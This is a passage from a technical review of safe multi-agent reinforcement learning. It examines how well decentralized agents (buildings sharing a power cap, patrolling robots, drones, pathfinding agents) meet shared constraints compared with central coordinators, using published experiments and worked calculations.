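The decay assumption is stricter than it looks, because the sum includes an agent's influence on itself. One of Ying and colleagues' test environments doesn't satisfy it. Ten agents stand in a line, each with a state of 0 or 1, and γ is 0.99. An agent in the middle that chooses action 0 always moves to state 0. If it chooses action 1, it moves to state 1 with probability 1 when the next agent is in state 1, and 0.8 otherwise. By direct calculation, the agent's own action contributes 2 to the sum and the next agent contributes at least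 0.4. The total is at least 2.4, which exceeds the maximum of about 2.02.

Influence still fades quickly along this line. As long as the agents in the middle choose action 1, each link passes on only a fifth of a change. A change three links away shifts an agent's probabilities by 0.8 percentage points, so nearby information can be enough even where the theorem doesn't apply.

In the building district, the batteries don't affect one another, so the decay assumption is easy to satisfy between buildings. But a building ten links away counts as much toward the power cap as the one next door. The theorem doesn't cover such a cap, because it requires each limit to concern a single agent's own states and actions. The district would need a way to carry information across the whole network, such as consensus steps on a common price.

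### Changing the communication radius

Ying and colleagues also varied the radius in their own method. They used different constraints in these tests, so the results can't be combined with those in the tables. In Pistonball, each piston had to satisfy an entropy constraint, which required it to spread its time over many states.

With ten pistons and communication radii from 0 to 3, reward was lowest without communication and highest at a radius of 2 or 3. A piston without neighbors can detect which side the ball is on but not when it will arrive, and it learns to maximize only its own reward. At a radius of 2, the first three pistons learned to lift the ball fully. They incurred a time penalty by doing so but gave the pistons further along more room to move.

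Violation stayed fairly low at every radius, as one would expect, since a piston can satisfy this constraint alone by moving around more. The result doesn't show that agents could respect a shared limit without communicating.

Wider radii generally slowed learning, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the larger input each agent has to process. The effect may depend on group size, though. With 20 pistons, learning took fewer iterations with a radius of 3 than with a radius of 1, and final performance was similar.

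In the other two environments, most of the benefit also came from communicating with immediate neighbors. For the ten agents in a line, radii of 1, 2 and 5 gave similar results. Without communication, the agents did slightly worse and violated their constraints more during training. In the wireless task, a radius of 1 clearly beat a radius of 0. The constraint favored predictable behavior, and the users learned a fixed plan in which no two of them sent to the same access point and some stopped sending altogether.

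Changing the radius simultaneously affects what an agent sees when it acts, what its critic sees, and whose rewards and limits it considers during training. An operator deciding whether to pay for communication links in a finished system would need to know the first effect alone. The sweep doesn't include, for example, agents that learn with information from their neighbors and then act without it.

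### Collisions and jointed robots

A collision limit is a better test of a coupled constraint. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained three agents to move to three targets under a limit of 0.5 on the average collision cost per episode. Their algorithm, MAP3O, replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty that applies only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. If the penalty's weight is at least as large as the correct multiplier, the penalized problem has the same best policy as the original constrained problem.

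In the paper's experiments, the version with centralized critics earned more reward and satisfied the constraints more strictly than the version with decentralized critics. The paper shows this only as learning curves, without a table, so the size of either gap is uncertain.

Besides using different critics, the two versions differ in whether the three agents share a single policy network (centralized) or each train their own (decentralized). Sharing a network made a big difference in some StarCraft experiments, so it may explain part of the improvement here. The decentralized agents also received the group's total reward and collision cost during training, and they might have done worse without this information.

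*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removes global information from MAPPO-Lagrangian more systematically. Its algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, still updates agents in turn, but each agent uses only information from within κ links. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions about how influence decays with distance, these local updates can still improve the joint policy and satisfy the constraints. They tested the algorithm on jointed robots like those of Gu and colleagues. According to their conference slides, performance improved considerably when κ was 3 or more, approaching that of MAPPO-Lagrangian and exceeding it in some tasks.

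At least one of those tasks, the 4×2 Ant robot, may not test local information. The robot has four agents, each controlling two joints. If the radius counts links between agents, a radius of 3 connects every agent to all the others, so the algorithm would have had global information at the radius where it caught up. Its improvement over smaller radii would then suggest that global information is useful, not that agents can do without it. Pistonball and the wireless grid are better tests because a radius of 3 doesn't reach every agent in a row of ten pistons or a five-by-five grid.

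### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly compare new algorithms with MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, without removing global information from either. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) points out that fully distributed learning has received much less attention than centralized training, even without safety constraints.

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, go in the other direction and add information to CTDE. Their agents learn with centralized critics, but can also use a shared message board in operation. An agent that predicts danger posts its position, its intentions and whether it will give way. Others can read this before they act. On a set of simulated robots with speed-related safety costs, the results over three seeds were:

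| Method | Best return within the limit | Final cost | Highest cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

Co2PO's return was 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Patel and Truong report that its final policies met the limit, but its costs were much higher during training, which they describe as a deliberate choice to encourage exploration. Those higher costs may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for robots that learn in the real world. The return column is also optimistic for all three methods, because it uses the best evaluation that met the limit at any time during training, which may not be that of the final policy.

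Training the centralized baseline for longer can also change the outcome. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), MAPPO-Lagrangian met tight cost limits on only two of three robot tasks after one million interactions, while earning very little reward. After ten million, it met the limits on all three and earned far more reward on the two Ant tasks. MACPO met the limits on all three tasks after one million interactions but on only one after ten million. A decentralized algorithm that learns quickly could therefore appear to close the safety gap in a short experiment, but the gap could reopen with more training.

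The choice of price matters too. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that four baselines with centralized critics had operating costs close to those of their decentralized method in the building district. But the baselines used a fixed pair of price settings, while the decentralized method could adjust its own. The researchers chose that pair after training independent agents with 414 pairs, only seven of which kept the district within its limits. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of centralized critics from that of fixed prices.

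For larger teams, a centralized result may not be available. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), trained teams of up to ten agents to reach target positions under pairwise constraints. The agents exchange messages during operation to agree on their actions. The method achieved better combinations of reward and constraint satisfaction than baselines with fixed penalties, and worked at team sizes where centralized approaches become intractable. At those sizes, researchers can compare decentralized methods with each other but can't measure the safety gap directly.

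## Experiments that switch peer communication on and off

When agents share a limit on their total use of a resource, exchanging one number with their neighbors can replace a central coordinator almost completely. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on a district of buildings by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, who kept the trained policies fixed and changed only whether neighboring buildings exchanged their Lagrange multipliers. With the exchange, the district stayed under its power cap and met all demand, at a cost within 0.2% of its cost under a central price. Without it, the district stayed under the cap only by postponing some demand indefinitely. The result applies only where agents don't affect one another's states, and the researchers didn't test a simple alternative that needs no messages.

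### How the buildings agree on a price

Each building's software trains alone. Its policy takes a multiplier λ as an extra input and learns to minimize the building's electricity bill plus λ times its grid use. The training algorithm draws λ at random between 0 and 15, so the policy learns how to behave at any value in that range.

A second multiplier pushes each building to meet all of its own demand in the long run. Each building updates this multiplier from its own unmet demand, so the update needs no messages. Buildings of the same type share a policy, and training the two policies in the experiment took 27 minutes on an ordinary 16-core processor.

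The buildings coordinate only during operation. In each one-hour time step, every building acts on its current price and then updates that price as buildings A, B and C did in the earlier example. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set the price step size η to 0.01 and used one consensus step per hour, which moved a building's price 1% of the way (μ = 0.01) toward its neighbors' average.

### The bound on constraint violation

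They prove that, in the long run, the district's average grid use is at most

$$c+\frac{L\sqrt{N}\,\eta\,\sigma\,\rho^{m}}{1-\rho^{m}}+N e .$$

Here $c$ is the cap and $N$ is the number of buildings. The middle term comes from disagreement about the price. In it, $L$ is the largest change in a building's grid use per unit of price, and σ measures how much grid use differs between buildings. The number ρ is the fraction of the most persistent disagreement that remains after one consensus step, which is lower in a better-connected network, and $m$ is the number of consensus steps per hour. The last term, which communication can't reduce, comes from imperfect policies, each of which may miss its ideal grid use by up to $e$.

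The effect of extra consensus steps depends heavily on the network. The table shows the factor $\rho^m/(1-\rho^m)$:

| ρ | 1 step per hour | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 19 | 4.5 |

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that their networks are connected well enough for one step per hour. The bound doesn't support this at their settings. With μ = 0.01, ρ is at least 0.99 in any network where some pair of buildings lacks a direct link. They measured $L$ at 8.44 kWh per unit of price. If the seven buildings' grid use is proportional to their demand, the middle term is at least 130 kWh, almost three times the cap of 47.1 kWh. The theory therefore does not explain the good experimental results. A larger μ would tighten the bound without extra messages, but shrinking η and μ together would hardly change it.

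The bound also assumes that the average price approaches the one a coordinator would set. This can fail when some buildings have more neighbors than others. Take the row of three buildings A, B and C, with a cap of 30 kW, a price step of 0.1 and consensus steps that move each price halfway to its neighbors' average. Suppose the buildings draw 13, 7 and 13 kW at a common price of 1. Their own updates change the prices to 1.3, 0.7 and 1.3, and the consensus step returns all three to 1. The price never rises, although the district is 3 kW over its cap, because B has two neighbors and its low consumption therefore counts twice as much as the high consumption of A or C.

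### The demand-response experiment

The main test used seven buildings in two weakly connected groups. One building in each group had twice the demand of the others. The cap on average grid use was 27% of peak demand, and each run lasted 3,000 hours.

The district stayed under the cap with and without the exchange, but without it the backlog of postponed demand kept growing and operating costs were higher. The multipliers of the two high-demand buildings also rose to the ceiling of 15 and stayed there. With the exchange, the buildings' prices converged and the backlog stayed stable.

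A short calculation explains the failure. When the district meets all demand, it uses 44.9 kWh an hour. If grid use is proportional to demand, that is 5.0 kWh for an ordinary building and 10.0 kWh for a high-demand one. An equal share of the cap is only 6.7 kWh, so a high-demand building without messages can't meet its demand at any price, while the five ordinary buildings together leave 8.7 kWh unused. The same calculation for other caps gives:

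| Cap, share of peak demand | Cap (kWh) | Equal share (kWh) | Can the district meet all demand? | Is an equal share enough for a high-demand building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.9 | 5.0 | No | No |
| 27% | 47.1 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 52.4 | 7.5 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 69.8 | 10.0 | Yes | Barely |
| 50% | 87.3 | 12.5 | Yes | Yes |

The experiments fit this pattern. With the exchange, the buildings found a stable solution at caps of 30% and above but not at 20%. Without it, they failed at both 30% and 40%.

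Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that the exchange is necessary, but switching it off left the buildings with equal shares, which are a poor choice when their demands differ. A planner who knew the demands could have assigned 5.2 kWh to each ordinary building and 10.5 kWh to each high-demand one, and the buildings could have kept to those shares without messages. With the exchange, nobody needs to know the demands in advance, an advantage that matters most when demands change.

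### Comparison with a central price

To measure how much decentralization hurts performance, the researchers replaced the buildings' separate prices with a single price, which a central "oracle" updated at every step using the true average consumption of all seven buildings. Both versions used the same policies and the same 10 random seeds.

| | Neighbor exchange | Central price |
|---|---|---|
| Grid use (kWh, cap 47.14) | 44.887 | 44.888 |
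| Runs within the cap | 100% | 100% |
| Energy cost relative to central price | +0.086% ± 0.075 | |
| Cumulative unmet demand (kWh) | −158 | −108 |
| Average multiplier | 1.49 | 2.11 |

Negative unmet demand means that the buildings met some demand early. The safety gap is zero and the performance gap is less than 0.2%.

The near-identical grid use is partly to be expected. If a district meets all of its demand, its average grid use equals average demand minus what the batteries supply. Coordination can more easily change when the buildings draw power than how much they draw. Energy cost is a better measure because it depends on timing. The multipliers differ by 0.62, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies tolerate errors in the price. Such tolerance also means that a coordinator's more accurate price had little chance to improve the outcome. A cap closer to 45 kWh would have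 been a harder test.

The oracle is a coordinator that only sets a price, and each building still chooses its own actions. In theory, a joint controller would do no better here, because there is no duality gap when each agent's rewards, costs and state depend only on its own actions. It could still do somewhat better if the policies are imperfectly trained.

Fixed prices can also work without messages, but they are hard to find. Only seven of the 414 pairs of multipliers were feasible. Their λ values ranged from 6 to 15, and each worked only with particular values of the second multiplier. Someone had to check the whole district's consumption to identify these pairs, and a fixed price can't respond when demand changes.

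The four CTDE baselines used one of these pairs, with λ = 8 and the second multiplier set to −8. The researchers ran each method 10 times and reported grid use for the run that came closest to meeting the cap. MAPPO and one other baseline stayed near the cap, while the remaining two exceeded it. Including a CTDE method with adjustable multipliers, such as MAPPO-Lagrangian, would have made the comparison fairer.

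### Larger groups and other kinds of problem

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also ran groups of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings with the same two policies. Running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the multipliers converged to a common value at every size. The researchers report neither constraint violation nor cost for these runs, so the results don't show whether the method keeps large groups within a cap.

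Convergence in large groups also depends on the shape of the network. With μ = 0.01, the most persistent disagreement halves in about 15 days in a ring of 10 buildings, but would take about 400 years to halve in a ring of 1,000. A few long-distance links or a larger μ would speed this up considerably.

The method relies on three conditions:

- One agent's actions don't change another agent's state.
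- Total reward and total cost are sums of the agents' own rewards and costs.
- The limit applies to a long-run average.

Charging electric vehicles from a shared supply could meet all three conditions. Robots in a shared workspace and cars in traffic don't, because one robot can block another and each car affects the others' travel times. The third condition matters even in the district, where peak demand is 3.7 times the cap, so the buildings could keep their average demand within the cap and still overload a transformer for an hour.

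### Caps that change only occasionally

Agents can also coordinate by learning unequal shares of a resource instead of relying on a planner to set them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) studies devices that can process a task themselves, postpone it or send it to a shared server. Sending is attractive for a single device, but the server slows down when many devices send at once. Each device therefore has a cap on how often it may use the server, and the only information the devices share is the list of these caps.

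Between changes to the list, each device learns on its own, using a private Lagrange multiplier to stay within its cap and assuming that the others use their caps in full. With 10 devices and caps of 20%, this assumption means that a device sending a task will find an average of 1.8 others at the server. Estimating the average slowdown from this figure is exact if the slowdown grows in proportion to the number of other devices. If it grows with the square of that number and the devices act independently, the estimate is $1.8^2=3.24$ units, but the actual average is 4.68.

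The caps then change to improve the group's total. Raising one device's cap helps that device and slows down the others, so each update has to combine information from all of them. The devices need no messages between updates. Fox and colleagues suggest that servers could broadcast the new caps or that devices could agree on them through consensus steps, but leave the choice open.

In simulations averaged over 15 runs, this method earned more than independent Q-learning at every group size. In the larger groups, independent learners did worse than devices that never used the server at all. MAPPO was competitive in small groups but fell behind as they grew. With 10 devices, it needed about six times as much training to reach a similar reward. Fox and colleagues left out IPPO, arguing that its larger networks tend to overfit in such small environments, and MAPPO's neural network may have had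 the same problem.

These results concern only the performance gap. The caps are meant to reduce congestion, and exceeding one for a while does no direct harm, so the study doesn't test whether rarely updated caps can enforce a safety limit.

### Agents that affect one another

In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Ali Kahe and Hamed Kebriaei tested multiplier consensus in a setting where agents do affect a shared state. Five producers each choose how much to make, as in the Cournot model of competition from economics, but they cooperate to maximize their average profit. Higher total output lowers the market price and changes how strongly the price responds to output in the next period. A shared constraint effectively caps the average market price at 3.75. Without it, the average could be as high as 5.

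In each learning step, every producer averages its multiplier and its critic's parameters with those of its neighbors, then adjusts the multiplier using its own estimate of its contribution to the constraint. The averaging weights give every producer equal influence on the group's average, so the method avoids the problem that arose when building B counted twice.

In the simulation, the multipliers converged to a common value and constraint violation stayed close to zero while the producers' costs fell. But the experiment included no run without communication and none with a central coordinator, so it doesn't measure the effect of either. The producers also saw the full state and everyone's output, which is far more than a building in the district knows about its neighbors.

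Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the multipliers agree in the long run, but they need an extra condition to show that the agreed value satisfies the constraints. The two loading robots, for example, used identical multipliers and still broke one of their limits in every round. Kahe and Kebriaei's bound on lost performance is loose, because even with perfect policies it never falls below the sum of the multipliers' maximum allowed values.

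### Lost messages

Real networks drop messages, but the district experiment didn't simulate this. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a team of robots that patrols more regions than it has members. Each region must have at least one robot in it for a required share of the time. Each robot knows only its own position, and in every time step each link between two robots works with probability $p$.

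The robots train together with a shared set of multipliers, one for each region, and then act separately. In operation, they exchange single bits that record whether any robot was in a given region at a given time. When a link works, a robot copies any "yes" that its neighbor has and it lacks. After a round of $T$ steps, each robot raises its multipliers for neglected regions and lowers them for regions that had more than enough visits. The multipliers deliberately never settle, because their changes make the robots rotate between regions.

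Before each update, a robot also multiplies its old prices by $1-a$, so that past errors gradually fade. Agorio and colleagues prove that the expected error in a robot's prices, compared with those of a coordinator with complete reports, is at most

$$\frac{\eta D}{a\,p\,T},$$

where $D$ is the number of links between the two robots that are furthest apart. The bound follows from how long a bit takes to cross the network. In a row of five robots, $D$ is 4. If links work half the time, a bit needs eight steps on average to get from one end to the other, so in a round of 100 steps mainly the last few reports are incomplete. If links work only a tenth of the time, it needs 40 steps.

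The guarantees are weaker when links are unreliable. With $M$ regions, the long-run share of time that a robot is present in each region falls short of its target by at most $\sqrt{aM}$, provided that $a$ is large enough. The required $a$ is proportional to $1/p$, so this bound doubles if links work a quarter as often. With six regions and $a=0.001$, the bound is 7.7 percentage points. Designers can compensate by raising every target by this amount, if the team has enough spare capacity. In simulation, five robots communicating over a changing network patrolled six regions and met their targets in every run. An earlier version of the method, in *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024), also met its targets in a simulation with intermittent communication.

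Lost messages do little harm in patrolling. A missing bit can only make a robot treat a region as empty when it wasn't, so the robot sets its price for that region too high and visits more often than necessary. Under a power cap, losing a report of high consumption would have the opposite effect, and the other agents would limit their own consumption less.

The district's one-number exchange should also tolerate short outages. Suppose a high-demand building loses contact when its price is 1.5 and keeps drawing 10 kWh an hour. Its price then rises by about 0.03 an hour, so it takes more than 17 days to reach the ceiling of 15. The experiment without communication ran for 3,000 hours, equivalent to an outage of about four months.

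### Delayed and corrupted messages

The evidence on delays is thinner. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) points out that earlier studies of communicating agents set delays in advance instead of modeling a realistic network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) makes a similar criticism and argues that existing methods for handling delays would probably not work in places such as caves or under water. Neither criticism is specifically about shared safety limits. An hour's delay should matter little in the district, where prices change slowly, but even a much shorter delay could be serious for two vehicles on a collision course.

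A corrupted message can do more damage than a lost one, because consensus steps spread the error. Suppose building C in the row of three has a fault and always sends a price of 0. It draws its fair share of 10 kW, but A and B draw 12 kW each, which puts the district 4 kW over its cap. If C worked properly, the average price would rise by 0.15 per round until the buildings cut back. With the fault, direct calculation shows that A's and B's prices stop rising at 1.4 and 1.0. If those prices are too low to change their behavior, the district stays over its cap indefinitely. A building that always sent a price of 15 would instead push its neighbors to postpone demand that the district could easily supply.

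In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) study attackers who tamper with agents' observations rather than their messages. The upper bound they derive on the added safety cost grows with the square of the number of affected agents.

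## Collision avoidance with central and distributed control

Robots that rely on local information can avoid collisions about as well as centrally controlled ones if they sense each other in time and all follow the same rule. They usually make less progress, however, because they slow down, wait or block one another. A minimum distance is a hard constraint, but it is easier to follow without a coordinator than a power cap, because each robot can sense its neighbors.

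### How a barrier function limits speed

A control barrier function turns a minimum distance into a limit on how fast robots may approach each other. The function, written $h$, depends on the robots' positions and, if they can't stop instantly, on their speeds. It is zero or positive in states from which the robots can stay safe. Their actions must satisfy

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and α is a positive constant. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Robots that start with $h\ge 0$ and always satisfy the inequality therefore never collide.

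Suppose robots A and B drive toward each other along a line. They are 3 meters apart and must stay at least 1 meter apart. Let $h$ be the distance to spare, which is 2 meters, and set α to 1 per second. If A and B approach at speeds $u_A$ and $u_B$, then $h$ falls at the rate $u_A+u_B$, and the inequality becomes

$$u_A+u_B\le 2\ \text{m/s}.$$

With half a meter to spare, the limit would be 0.5 m/s. A smaller α lowers the limit, so at α = 0.1 the robots could approach at only 0.2 m/s with 2 meters to spare.

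A safety filter corrects proposed actions just enough to satisfy such a limit. A central filter takes both robots' proposed speeds and finds the closest pair within the limit, measured by the sum of squared changes. The robots can't solve this problem separately because, as *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) points out, the constraint on one robot's action depends on the other's action.

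A distributed filter can instead give each robot half the limit, here 1 m/s. Negative speeds in the table mean a robot is backing away.

| Speeds that A and B want (m/s) | Central filter | Half of the limit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −0.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Both filters keep the robots safe in every case, and the distributed one needs no messages. But when B stands still or backs away, A can't use the half that B leaves unused. Equal shares of the power cap caused the same problem for the high-demand buildings.

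Robots can also deadlock. Suppose A and B want to swap places in an open hall and meet exactly head-on. The smallest correction makes each robot slow down without swerving, so they stop about a meter apart and stay there. A central filter would stop them in the same way, because it too considers only the next moment. To get past each other, they need a planner that looks further ahead or a convention such as passing on the right.

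### A central filter on separately acting agents

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) adds a central filter to three simulated agents trained with centralized training and decentralized execution (CTDE). Each agent chooses its own acceleration on the way to its target. The filter then collects all three choices and corrects them together before the agents move, so the system still needs a coordinator at every step of operation.

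In ordinary runs, the filter prevented every collision, both during and after training. The researchers then made the task harder by starting agents in unsafe positions or adding random disturbances. They compared a strict filter, which never accepts a violation, with a soft one, which accepts a violation at a high penalty. The table gives the average number of collisions in tests of 100 episodes.

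| | Unsafe starts | Random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,387 | 1,500 |
| Strict filter | 137 | 678 |
| Soft filter | 53 | 41 |

The strict filter fails when no available action satisfies every limit. This happened in 21% of episodes with unsafe starts and 57% of those with disturbances. The soft filter still finds the least bad action in these cases, but central coordination can't guarantee safety once the agents can no longer brake or turn in time.

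Sheebaelhamd and colleagues report that the filters didn't stop agents from learning to reach their targets. However, with unsafe starts, the average training reward was lower with the soft filter (−136) than without a filter (−94), and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They didn't test a distributed filter, so the experiment shows that filtering is useful but not whether a central filter is better than a distributed one. They suggest that agents could learn from the filter's corrections and eventually do without it.

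### Learning to imitate a central filter

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, trained local policies in much this way. In their method, also called GCBF+, every robot has its own barrier value, which a neural network computes from the robots and obstacles within its sensing radius. A second network chooses the robot's action from the same information. Training uses eight robots and repeats four steps:

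1. The robots follow their current policy and record what happens.
2. The algorithm labels a situation unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the robot stays clear of collisions for a set number of steps afterwards. It leaves all other situations unlabeled.
3. A central filter uses the current barrier network to find the actions closest to those of a simple controller that heads straight for the goals.
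4. The barrier network learns to fit the labels and the inequality, and the policy learns to imitate the central filter.

After training, the robots no longer need the central filter. They also don't need to send each other their next actions, as long as they all follow the same learned policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single barrier function of this kind can keep a group of any size safe. The proof requires the inequality to hold exactly, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately. Garg and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that learned barrier functions have safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

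The GCBF+ experiments also included central and distributed filters with hand-designed barrier functions. The central filters needed too much computation to run with more than 32 robots. Distributed filters with α = 0.1 kept robots about as safe as GCBF+ did, but many robots failed to reach their goals. With α = 1, the distributed filters caused more collisions because their corrections exceeded what the robots' motors could do. Another distributed version, which brakes as hard as possible whenever it can't find a safe action, kept nearly all robots safe, but many never reached their goals. The paper shows the results for small groups only as plots, so it doesn't give a numerical value for the gap between central and distributed filters.

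### Safety as teams grow

Crowding matters more than the number of robots. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of robots in a fixed area from 8 to 1,024, making it 128 times as crowded. GCBF+ kept more than 80% of the robots free of collisions in groups of over 1,000. That is a weak result for a hard rule, because at a safety rate of 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots collide at least once.

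The share of robots that reached their goals also fell as the area filled up. With two other methods, a reinforcement learning method called InforMARL and a distributed planner, nearly all robots kept arriving, but more of them collided. Zhang and colleagues think some robots fail to arrive under GCBF+ because they get stuck in deadlocks, which its simple goal-seeking controller can't resolve. Many robots that did arrive were late. In one test with 1,024 robots, about 90% reached their goals within ten times the time the simple controller took when it ignored collisions.

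GCBF+ did much better in larger spaces. With 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without colliding. In the two-dimensional version of this test, the robots' bodies covered less than 1% of the floor, compared with about 13% in the most crowded fixed-area test with the same kind of robot.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) introduced another method, Def-MARL, in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. It uses CTDE and aims for zero violations. A Lagrange multiplier works badly for this goal because violation can't fall below a limit of zero, so the multiplier can only increase and training becomes unstable.

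Def-MARL instead gives each policy a cost budget as an extra input. With a small budget, the policy concentrates on the task, and with a large one, it can put safety first. During operation, each robot looks for the smallest budget at which it predicts no violation. A policy trained with eight robots was then tested on larger teams in spaces that were no more crowded.

| Robots | Share of robots that stayed safe | Average number of unsafe robots per run |
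|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 |

The safety rate and the task cost hardly change. But a rate per robot can mislead. According to the last column, which is calculated from the safety rates, most runs with 512 robots probably contain at least one violation. An operator who has to shut down the whole floor after a crash would care more about the share of runs without violations.

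A wider safety margin can prevent most of the remaining violations. In a task with three robots, it raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% but also increased the task cost by about 25%.

In theory, connected robots should compare their budgets and all use the largest. In tests on six tasks with three robots each, the average safety rate was 98.3% both with and without this exchange, and the cost was slightly lower without it. Even without the exchange, the robots' observations could include data received from neighbors, so the result doesn't show that they could do without communication altogether.

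### Drones with central and distributed planners

The Def-MARL experiments with real drones compared central and distributed control more directly. Both baselines used model predictive control, in which a computer plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first part and then plans again. The central version planned for all drones together, while in the distributed version each drone planned for itself and assumed the others would keep their current velocity.

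In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. Each method had 16 runs per task.

| | Def-MARL | Central planner | Distributed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, successful runs | 100% | 87.5% with assigned goals, 0% without | 62.5% with assigned goals |
| Target, runs without a safety violation | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
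| Target, average time steps out of view | 85.5 | 206 | 251 |

The two planners differed clearly in safety on the target task, with 16 safe runs against 7. In the corridor, the difference between 14 and 10 successful runs could be due to chance, but the planners failed in different ways. A drone sometimes got stuck behind the corridor under the central planner. Under the distributed planner, the drones' predictions failed when a neighbor changed speed or direction, and drones came closer to each other than the rules allowed, though they never touched.

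When goals weren't assigned to individual drones, the central planner failed completely because of its optimization method. It sent the drone closest to the goals ahead and left the others behind, a poor solution that small changes couldn't improve. Def-MARL's policies had learned to take turns in the corridor, so a distributed system can beat a central one that plans badly. But 16 safe runs out of 16 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

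Laboratory tests like these don't always run on distributed hardware. The GCBF+ drone experiments had no collisions in 32 trials with six drones, but one laptop calculated every drone's commands. Although each command used only local information, the experiments didn't test how the drones would perform with separate computers and unreliable links.

### Pathfinding on the same maps

Larger comparisons exist for multi-agent pathfinding, in which each agent on a grid has a goal and, at every time step, moves to a neighboring cell or waits. A run succeeds if all agents are at their goals before time runs out. Solutions are better when the agents take fewer total steps to get there. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) tested central planners and learned decentralized policies on the same maps.

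Agents can't collide in POGEMA. If two agents choose the same cell, the simulator normally makes both wait. The simulator acts as a central safety filter, so poor coordination causes delays or failures instead of constraint violations. The benchmark therefore measures a performance gap but doesn't measure how safe these policies would be on robots without such a filter.

The hardest coordination problems were small puzzles, in which two to four agents share a five-by-five grid with narrow passages.

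| Method | How it coordinates | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | Central planner | 100% | 21 |
| SCRIMP | Learned, with communication | 85% | 78 |
| DCC | Learned, with communication | 74% | 94 |
| QPLEX | CTDE, no communication | 51% | 235 |
| IQL | Independent critics with shared weights, no communication | 47% | 250 |
| MAMBA | CTDE with communication | 40% | 174 |

Failed runs probably account for much of the difference in steps, since each can add several hundred. MAMBA's agents communicate but did worse than agents that don't, so communication alone isn't enough for success. SCRIMP and DCC were designed for pathfinding, while the last three are general learning methods.

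The gap was much smaller when agents received a new goal each time they reached one. In this version, agents don't all have to be at their goals at once. On city maps, the number of goals reached per time step was:

| Agents | RHCR, a central planner | MATS-LP, decentralized | Follower, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 128 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| 192 | 4.22 | 4.04 | 3.95 |
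| 256 | 5.13 | 4.69 | 4.81 |

Agents in the two decentralized methods, MATS-LP and Follower, do not communicate. The better of the two methods matched the central planner, RHCR, with 64 agents and fell about 6% behind with 256. On the puzzle maps, where agents have to make way for each other, MATS-LP reached 27% fewer goals than RHCR, and Follower reached 41% fewer.

Central planning isn't always slower. The table gives the total computing time for all runs on two kinds of map.

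| Task and method | Warehouse (hours) | City maps (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One goal each: LaCAM, central | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| One goal each: SCRIMP, decentralized | 16.54 | 21.63 |
| New goals: RHCR, central | 17.04 | 6.28 |
| New goals: Follower, decentralized | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| New goals: MATS-LP, decentralized | 163.68 | 129.78 |

LaCAM was about 70 times faster than SCRIMP in the warehouse, while RHCR was about 25 times slower than Follower. This comparison somewhat favors the central planners, because a real fleet could split a decentralized method's computation among its robots.

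### How far the newest solvers have closed the gap

Learned solvers have improved quickly since then. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) trained policies by imitation and clearly beat SCRIMP and DCC on random maps and mazes. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) added training on situations where the policy did badly. This let a network with 2 million parameters outperform the original 85-million-parameter network in some tests. The researchers also ran the smaller network with up to 1,048,576 agents on a single map.

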